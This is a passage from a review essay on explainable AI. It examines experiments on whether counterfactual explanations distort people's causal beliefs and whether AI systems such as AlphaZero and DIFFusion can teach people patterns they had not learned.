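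One group heard nothing about AI. Another was told that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers made up the AI and its explanations.

Participants then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. The "expectation" question was whether they would expect people with, say, an office plant to earn more. The "action" question was whether they would recommend that Tom get one to try to raise his salary. Someone who distinguishes correlation from causation could rate the penthouse high on expectation and low on action.

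| Groups compared | Expectation | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and no AI | Different (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
| Counterfactuals and no AI | Different (p = 0.002) | Higher with counterfactuals (p < 0.001) |
| Counterfactuals and prediction | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | Higher with counterfactuals (p < 0.001) |

The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend acting on a factor, but did not clearly change how well they thought it predicted salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed causal beliefs, and that people were not just confusing a good predictor with a cause. The effect came from seven of the nine factors. Recommendations did not change significantly for the other two, education and sector, which participants already thought worth acting on.

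The effect was small. Differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. A recommendation is also an indirect measure of a causal belief, since someone might suggest a plant because it is cheap and harmless. The counterfactual group also had more information than the prediction group, because it knew that each factor alone would have changed the AI's answer. If this information explained the result, expectations should have risen too, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest rise. No group saw another kind of explanation, so we can't tell whether feature scores would have had the same effect.

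### The correlation warning

The second experiment, with 271 new participants, repeated the three conditions and added a version of each with a warning. In the counterfactual condition, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations describe these correlations. Participants read it on a separate page and saw a reminder before the questions.

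People who saw counterfactuals without the warning again gave the highest action ratings. The warning significantly lowered their ratings (p = 0.01), which then no longer clearly differed from those of people who had seen only a prediction. It had no significant effect in the other conditions or on expectations.

The warning removed the measurable extra effect of the counterfactuals, but it may not have removed the whole error. Recommendations also differed between people who saw only a prediction and people who heard nothing about AI (p = 0.02). The prediction alone may therefore have shifted causal beliefs, and the warning brought the counterfactual group back only to that level. Participants also answered right after the reminder, which may have hinted at the answers the researchers wanted. The experiment doesn't show whether people would remember such a warning after weeks of using a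 real system.

Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in topics that people know less well, though they have not tested this. They point out that counterfactuals raised recommendations even for factors that participants thought were only weakly related to salary, and that in an unfamiliar topic most factors might seem weakly related to the outcome.

### From salaries to scientific images

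A specialist who sees an eye photograph redrawn with paler eyelid margins receives the same kind of information as Tom's friends. The redrawn photograph shows that the classifier would have given a higher probability of high HbA1c if the margins had been paler. The specialist could easily conclude that high blood sugar makes the eyelid margins pale. Here the outcome is taken to cause the feature, rather than the reverse, but the mistake is similar because makeup or the selection of patients could have produced the association.

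This parallel is an inference. Tešić and Hahn's participants were lay people reading sentences about a familiar subject, whereas scientists are trained to distinguish correlation from causation. But many lay people have presumably also heard that correlation isn't causation, and a reminder still changed the participants' answers.

Published research suggests that training doesn't always prevent the mistake, though this evidence concerns feature attributions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), published applied papers have claimed that one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon, which no standard attribution method can show without strong additional assumptions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes a similar problem in business research, where authors start with how a feature affects a model's prediction and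 end up describing how it relates to the real outcome, typically without acknowledging the shift.

Some evidence also comes from professionals at work. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave counselors at a public employment service a model that predicted which job seekers risked long-term unemployment. The counselors made worse decisions when the explanation of a prediction showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to this feature and away from others, so the counselors gave it too much causal weight. The experiment is more direct evidence for the effect on decisions than for this account of its cause.

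### Counterfactual and causal explanations compared

Reading a model's explanations causally can help people when its features really are causes. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) used a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

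The 127 participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also received counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another received causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group learned only that John was over the limit. All participants then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

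| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (summed ratings) | Trust (summed ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Only the counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, by fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ clearly from either. Yet people found counterfactuals much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations. Anyone comparing the two by these ratings would expect a difference in understanding that the test didn't establish.

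Much of the gap in ratings comes from the low scores for causal explanations, since counterfactuals did not score significantly higher than no explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal sentences added little to what participants could already see, such as the table showing that John drank 4 units. The counterfactual added that 3 units would have kept him under the limit, which is in effect another worked example.

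People also did better with categorical features, which have a few separate values, than with continuous ones, which vary along a scale. Between practice and test, accuracy rose for gender and stomach fullness but not for units, weight or duration. This happened whichever explanation people received, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals work better for categorical features. The number of values may matter more than the type, since accuracy tended to fall as the number of values rose. Gender and stomach fullness each had two values, while duration had 60 in the cases. Many properties in medical images, such as the width of a vessel or the paleness of an eyelid, are continuous, so people may have trouble learning from counterfactuals about them too.

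Celar and Byrne adapted the alcohol app and added one about chemical safety, which used the same cases and rule but renamed the features as unfamiliar technical terms such as "PNEC rating". Their 177 participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the apps' answers equally well with either. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing on either app.

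The result changed when another 173 people had to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Their decisions matched the AI's more often after counterfactuals than after causal explanations when the outcome was good, but less often when it was bad. In both cases the more useful explanation was the one that mentioned danger ("would have been over the limit" for good outcomes and "was over the limit" for bad ones). Mentioning danger may matter more than using a counterfactual.

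In two further experiments, the apps gave the opposite answer every time, with reversed explanations. People rated the explanations for alcohol as less helpful than those for chemicals, and their answers agreed with the AI's less often. They could tell that something was wrong with the alcohol explanations but had no knowledge to check the chemical ones against. A scientist looking at a pattern that nobody has described is probably between these two cases, with relevant background knowledge but no known answer.

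### Newer experiments

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 also disagree, partly because they measure different things. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, one saw feature scores, one saw ordinary "point" counterfactuals, which give a single changed value for a feature, and one saw "interval" counterfactuals, which give a range of values.

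People with interval counterfactuals estimated the true prices significantly better than people without explanations. People with point counterfactuals or feature scores also did better, but not significantly. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of explanation, so their description of interval counterfactuals as clearly superior is too strong.

In the next task, participants had to predict both the true price and the AI's estimate without seeing the AI's answer. No group did significantly better than another, so the experiment found no gain in forward simulation. The better estimates in the first task may partly reflect reliance on the AI's answer, which was on the screen. In a later task, participants generally made smaller errors when they followed the AI. The interval group followed it more often than the control group did when all the information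 about the house was available.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found almost the reverse of what Warren and colleagues found. Among 288 people judging loan applications, counterfactuals improved overall accuracy even though people found them less understandable. With counterfactuals, people followed the AI more when it was right, and with less mental effort. This helps with loan decisions, but people can accept correct advice without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

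Some studies do report better demonstrated understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict an AI's decisions but did not reliably raise their trust. It also mentions one by van der Waa and colleagues that found higher satisfaction and trust but no significant gain in prediction.

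Several differences between the experiments could explain this disagreement. A counterfactual with exact numbers gives people more to learn from than one that says "fewer units". When the topic is familiar, people can fill gaps with what they already know. The result also depends on what counterfactuals are compared with, since Warren and colleagues found a gain over no explanation but none over a causal sentence. Finally, interpreting explanations causally helps people if the AI follows a real causal formula, but would mislead them when they act on that interpretation if the AI has only learned correlations.

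Domnich and colleagues analyzed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals, and their results suggest that people may even prefer counterfactuals that sound causal. Satisfaction was highest when people thought the suggested change was feasible and believed it would bring about the desired outcome. That belief is close to a causal one. A designer who chose explanations by satisfaction could therefore favor those that seem to offer a way to change real outcomes, whether or not they do.

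Automated scores don't solve this problem. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found that standard automated measures, such as how many features change and how close the result is to real data, were only weakly related to ratings from 167 people. Neither the measures nor the ratings tested understanding.

People can also draw wrong conclusions about the model from a counterfactual. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews about credit scores, seven of the nine participants assumed that the features changed in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. But Wachter and colleagues' examples showed that which features change can depend on how the method measures distance. One participant still made this assumption about importance after reading a feature attribution, which directly shows how much each feature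 mattered. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot might correct this mistake, but their online experiment did not test the chatbot on counterfactuals.

Letting people edit a model's input themselves may help some of them. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), participants could edit an image and watch the model's prediction and explanation change. Twelve found this overwhelming, partly because there were 64 possible edited images. But six used the edits to correct their reading of another explanation that had confused them.

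An experiment proposed at the information systems conference AMCIS 2026 would compare counterfactuals directly with feature scores. The researchers predict that counterfactuals will create a stronger illusion of explanatory depth, because they are simpler and more intuitive, and that experts will be less susceptible. They plan to measure the illusion as the gap between perceived and objective understanding. The abstract reports no results. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals less understandable, which counts somewhat against the premise that they are simpler and more intuitive. The abstract also mentions no measure of causal beliefs, so even a clear result might not show whether feature scores encourage causal beliefs as much as counterfactuals do.

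## Experiments on teaching people the pattern

People can follow an explanation while looking at it and still be unable to solve new cases without it. In a teaching experiment, participants study a pattern with an AI's help and then solve new cases alone, so they can't read the answer off a heat map or copy the AI's answer.

Warren and colleagues used such a test for the alcohol limit, and Shymanski and colleagues used one for Social Security. People had written both rules, whereas a scientist would want to learn a pattern that no person could have taught.

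### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems partly by whether they can teach. In his scheme, a weak system predicts better as it gets more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong system also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning, including the Go program AlphaGo, in the weak category.

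Improvement alone isn't enough, because people also learn from examples without any explanation. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes the criterion, people taught by an ultra-strong system must do better than someone who has studied only the training data. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write this as a difference between two randomly chosen groups:

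effect of the explanation = τ_ex − τ_h

Here τ_ex is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation, and τ_h is the average score of people who studied only examples. Both groups take the test on new cases, without their study material. The system can count as ultra-strong only if τ_ex is reliably higher than τ_h.

Teaching people a machine-learned rule can also make them perform worse. Michie thought that people can take in only what fits through a "human window", which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes as the limits that the brain's biology sets on calculation and memory. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning in 2018, using logical rules that a program had learned. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues,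 2020) then tested machine-learned rules for simple two-player games. People given rules that fitted such a window did better than people who studied on their own, while those given rules that didn't fit did significantly worse than people who had no help.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess concepts that only AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

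The researchers looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's internal activity, without using a sparse autoencoder. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and settles on one. For each position, the researchers compared the activity along the chosen continuation with that along rejected ones. They searched for a set of weights that scored the chosen continuation higher at every step, using as few of the activity's numbers as possible.

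Suppose the activity at one step is (2, 5, 1) in the chosen continuation and (1, 5, 3) in a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) separate the two using only the first number, giving scores of 2 and 1. If the same weights also separate good plans from bad ones in other positions, those plans may share an idea. The researchers call such positions prototypes of the concept.

Many of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

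- **Teachability.** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from AlphaZero's activity on its own games, and again from its activity on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if its own games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

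About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived. The novelty filter measures novelty only indirectly, by testing whether a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a grandmaster might still know an idea that passes. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have made them more likely to fit those games.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that chess networks encode human concepts less accurately in their deeper layers. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero.

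The students were four top grandmasters who all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no name or description for any concept, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

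| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47% correct. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small. If every change was a whole number of puzzles, this mix of rises and falls should give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

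In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn exposed Black's king just enough that White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterward.

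### The missing control group

No grandmasters took the second test without the lesson, or after a different lesson, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with four puzzles per concept, the second set could easily have been less difficult. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero preferred a quiet, strange-looking move, the grandmasters may also have picked up a general habit of looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but reply that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas.

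As a control for the weaker version of AlphaZero, the researchers trained some copies on a concept's prototypes and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the latter improved much less. The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions for the same length of time. But the copies trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so even a gain over a control group might partly reflect better practice material rather than knowledge of one concept.

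Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up, though world champions are hard to recruit. The study measured how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, but didn't test whether they went on to win more games. This omission matters little in chess, since AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, but it would matter a lot in medicine, where agreeing with a classifier may mean sharing its mistakes.

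### Butterflies and simulated black holes

Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, had proper comparison groups. Their tool, DIFFusion, makes counterfactual images, but unlike StylEx it doesn't use a classifier to generate them. Like MoPaDi, it turns an image into a list of numbers, shifts them toward the other class and has a diffusion model redraw the image. The direction of the shift is simply the difference between the two classes' average numbers:

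new numbers = original numbers + ω × (average of target class − average of original class)

The strength ω controls how much the image changes. The diffusion model also reuses noise patterns recovered from the original, so the rest of the picture stays much the same. The result shows how two collections of images differ, and a classifier serves only to select the smallest edit that changes its prediction.

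The researchers made such images for six datasets, including retinal scans, but taught people only two distinctions. One was between monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look very similar. The other was between simulated images of gas flowing into a black hole under two magnetic regimes, called MAD and SANE. According to Chiquier and colleagues, astronomers had no established description of the difference between MAD and SANE images, so this task comes close to teaching an undescribed pattern.

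The participants were students who knew nothing about either subject and volunteered in exchange for baked goods. There were three groups of ten. The first studied labeled images for three minutes. The other two groups spent one minute on labeled images and two on videos in which an image gradually turned into its counterfactual. One of these groups saw counterfactuals from DIFFusion and the other from the best rival method. Everyone then labeled 50 images, half from each class.

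| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Rival counterfactuals | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| DIFFusion counterfactuals | 90.8% | 87.8% |

Students who had seen DIFFusion's images did significantly better than those who had seen only labeled ones (p = 0.016 for black holes and 0.004 for butterflies). Their scores also varied less, and nine of ten scored above 80% on the butterflies. With ten people per group, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the experiment is the clearest evidence so far that counterfactual images can teach people something about the images themselves.

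The rival method's counterfactuals taught the students nothing measurable. On the butterflies, they changed the classifiers' answer every time, but they left out the black line across the viceroy's wing, which entomologists use to identify the species. An image can therefore pass an automated test for counterfactuals and still be useless for teaching, probably because the classifiers respond to changes that people don't notice.

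The students' tests used images from the same collections as their lessons, so any accidental difference between the two classes that students learned in the lessons would also have helped them on the tests. Chiquier and colleagues give an example with two grasses, squirreltail from dry places and Canada wild rye from humid ones. When DIFFusion redrew one as the other, it changed the background more than the plant. A student taught with these pictures might learn to recognize the climate instead of the grass, and would still score well on photographs from the same collection.

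### A strategy for finding faults

Ai and colleagues used words to teach people a strategy for finding a fault in as few tests as possible. If one of eight parts is broken, the best first test leaves four parts that could be broken, whatever the result. Testing one part on its own is usually less useful, since it will probably leave seven.

They scored each choice by how much uncertainty it was expected to remove. If p is the smaller share of the suspects after the split, the score is

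H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split of eight suspects scores 1, a split of two and six scores 0.81, and a split of one and seven scores 0.54. When no even split was possible, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test still scored 1.

A program learned the strategy from examples of electrical circuits and expressed it as logical rules. Language models translated the rules into plain English, and other language models rated the translations. The researchers checked the highest-rated translations for errors and chose among them, rejecting some because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

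The analysis covered 144 people recruited online: 40 practiced without explanations, 62 read the AI-written explanations and 42 read short ones by an expert. Everyone saw visual feedback on their practice answers, and the two groups with explanations also saw highlights in the feedback. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list, and the same strategy works for all three types.

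The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Neither the AI's explanations nor the expert's met Michie's criterion.

Expert explanations looked more helpful in a later, exploratory analysis of the 56 participants who scored in the higher half on the first trial. On circuits, those given expert explanations outperformed those given none by 1.08 standard deviations (p = 0.046), a large effect. The AI-written explanations again made no clear difference.

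This subgroup result is weak evidence, because the 56 participants were split into three groups of about 19 and the p-value is just under the usual threshold. The first trial also appears to have come after the lessons, so the explanations may have affected who ended up in the higher half. For the other two kinds of problem, the researchers found an advantage only after further splits, among slower readers for the lists and among faster readers for the harder water-pipe problems. A real effect could produce these results, but so could chance when many subgroups are tested.

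Ai and colleagues suggest that the AI's explanations were too long for the difficulty of the task, which would fit the earlier finding about the cognitive window. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the explanations, are also long out of date, and current models might write better ones.

The ratings will probably remain a problem, though. The judging models rated the pipeline's explanations above handwritten templates from two earlier experiments, even though those templates had taught people successfully. The models described the templates as lacking context and depth. A laboratory that chose its teaching material by such ratings could have discarded the lessons that worked.

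### Using a pattern and stating it

| | Schut and colleagues | Chiquier and colleagues | Ai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chess plans | Differences between images | Strategy for choosing tests |
| Students | 4 grandmasters | 10 students per group | 144 people online |
| Lesson | Solved puzzles | Images that change class | Written explanations |
| Feedback | AlphaZero's solutions | Labels on the images | Visual feedback on practice answers |
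| Compared with | Their own earlier scores | Labeled images alone | Practice alone |
| Result | 25% to 47% correct | 12 and 26 points higher | No significant difference |

The lessons without words worked better than the lesson in words, but this may be a coincidence because the experiments differ in so many ways. Pictures suit butterfly recognition because it is a visual task. The fault-finding strategy requires reasoning, and people may have worked out much of it from the feedback, which would leave little for an explanation to add.

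None of the experiments scored whether participants could state what they had learned. The experiment with grandmasters came closest, because the players wrote down their thinking. One explained that a queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared for a later advance. This covers only that move, but the concept is whatever the position has in common with the others. Schut and colleagues themselves found the concepts hard to put into words. They describe one as roughly maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

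For the black holes, the researchers did describe the difference. They write on their project page, *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, that SANE images tend to have more uniform wisps and MAD images a more prominent ring of light. But the students may have used something other than what the researchers saw. Baer and colleagues found that people can predict well and still name the wrong rule.

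### Whether skill counts as understanding

If understanding is an ability, as Ylikoski holds, a student who learns to sort black hole images has gained some understanding. Chiquier and colleagues point out that experts in many sciences also recognize differences they can't easily put into words. It would be odd to deny that these experts understand their subject better than beginners.

However, sorting is a narrow ability. A student who recognizes a MAD image may not be able to answer Ylikoski's what-if questions, such as how the image would change if the magnetic field were weaker. The grandmasters did better on such questions because they could follow AlphaZero's plan and say what each move prevented.

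Michie's definition of an ultra-strong system is stricter than the one used in the recent experiments. He required such a system to be strong first, meaning that it expressed its hypotheses in symbols, and also to improve people's performance. Ai and colleagues drop the requirement for symbols and accept lessons in any form, including pictures. DIFFusion would qualify on both subjects by their measure but not by Michie's, because its lessons contain no stated hypothesis.

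The stricter definition seems better suited to science, mainly because other people can check a stated rule. Suppose a student has learned to tell the two grasses apart by the backgrounds in the photographs. Any botanist will object if the student says "wild rye is the one with the green background". But if the student can only sort the photographs, the high score looks like knowledge of plants, and there is no stated rule for anyone to dispute. Heidari and Mohseni's standard for an understood finding excludes skills that people can't put into words for the same reason.

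A skill can still lead to a rule, and researchers could test whether this one has. They could teach a new group of students with the sentence about wisps and rings instead of counterfactuals. They could also measure the ring's brightness in simulated images not used in the lessons, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured colors around the fovea. If either method worked about as well for sorting the images as training with counterfactuals did, it would capture most of what was needed to tell them apart. If both worked much worse, the students trained with counterfactuals would know something that astronomers had not yet put into words.
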